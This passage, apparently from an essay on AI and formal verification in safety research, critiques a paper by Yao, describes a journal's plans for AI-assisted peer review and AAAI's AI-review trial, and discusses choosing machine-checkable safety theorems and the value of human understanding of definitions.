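Yao derives corollaries from the main theorem against whole areas of research, including interpretability and AI safety via debate. One corollary is that no universal approximator can give mathematical guarantees about another, because it would be unsafe itself. Lean provides a good counterargument, because people can trust a proof written by an unreliable language model once Lean's kernel has checked it.

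Near the end, Yao concedes that networks work well in practice because ordinary inputs rarely trigger the failures. That leaves the claim that some inputs will always make a large network fail. This may well be true, but it is much weaker than the title's claim, and the main theorem doesn't prove it.

### Automated reviewers

Authors may soon be able to produce another paper of this kind much faster than a reader can find these faults. The founders of the Alignment Journal expect authors and reviewers to use AI, and they would rather change incentives than restrict the tools. They are developing software to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm before sending a paper to reviewers. If the software is accurate enough, the journal may automatically return flagged papers to their authors.

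The journal's founders also plan to have language models suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields, since an editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion. Specialist companies sell AI-written reviews for about $30 each, and the founders expect to show reviewers such a report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion. Editors would also get warnings about text that looks machine-written. The founders don't consider this a reason for rejection, but they say such text is currently strongly associated with low quality.

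The best evidence they cite comes from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave each of its 22,977 submissions an AI-written review. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and took under 24 hours. The 5,834 survey responses rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, and one of their largest advantages was in finding technical errors. The AI reviewers were weak at judging novelty and significance. About 49% of human reviewers said the AI had missed something that people would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

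Such an AI reviewer might well notice that Yao's proof reverses the relation between two groups. It would probably help less with the Alignment Journal's other two criteria, insight and value.

The founders are also watching a proposal for authors and reviewers to argue their cases before an AI arbitrator. Its proponents think following an argument between two experts is easier than writing a full review, much as a weak judge can settle a hard question in the theory of debate. A journal called *Mirror* goes further by publishing research on language models that language models carried out and wrote up themselves, though the founders wondered whether anybody found it valuable.

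### Choosing what to prove

If AI systems do much of the research, somebody has to decide what they should work on. Precisely stated theoretical problems are an obvious choice, because people can check an answer without trusting the system that produced it. This strengthens the case for programmes like Kosoy's, which is short of researchers. The Manifund proposal is to state safety conjectures in Lean now and apply a lot of computing power to them later.

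In a discussion under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a supporter of formal guarantees wrote that experts expected AI systems to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and that this would lead to many more safety applications. The essay raises an objection that better provers don't remove. Engineers can calculate how likely a drone is to crash, but the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, and it usually depends on experience with earlier drones.

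Another risk is that researchers will choose problems because machines can check the answers. MIRI's early agenda favoured problems that people could start on immediately, and easier proofs make it more tempting to choose problems for convenience. A call for open mathematical problems on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, separately requires that a computer can verify a solution and that the solution is worth publishing and likely to lead to new mathematics.

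William Thurston thought mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why.

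Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For example, 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1². The first proof rearranges symbols using school algebra, but it leaves the fact mysterious. The second treats each sum of squares as the squared length of a complex number, and these squared lengths multiply when the numbers do. A proof assistant would accept either proof, but the second also gives people a reason why the fact is true and an idea they can use elsewhere.

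Avigad also argues that writing a definition can be a major achievement. Bernhard Riemann's definition of the zeta function for complex numbers, and the analysis he based on it, allowed others to prove in 1896 how the prime numbers thin out. Soares had valued logical induction for a similar reason.

AI systems can also choose and explain definitions, work often done in essays, so this won't necessarily become the scarce human contribution. Claude drafted most of Levine's invitation before he edited it, and other models wrote and sorted the problems. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, which a neural network could also have.

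In Levine's example, a tool for proving inequalities produces a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted, and she has to notice the difference. This suggests a narrower conclusion, that at least some people need to understand the definitions in a safety theorem well enough to object to them. People could ask an AI whether the definitions are right, but then they would have to trust its judgement about safety, which they hoped the theorem would make unnecessary. An essay can help people understand a definition, whoever writes it, if it explains in ordinary language what the definition leaves out.
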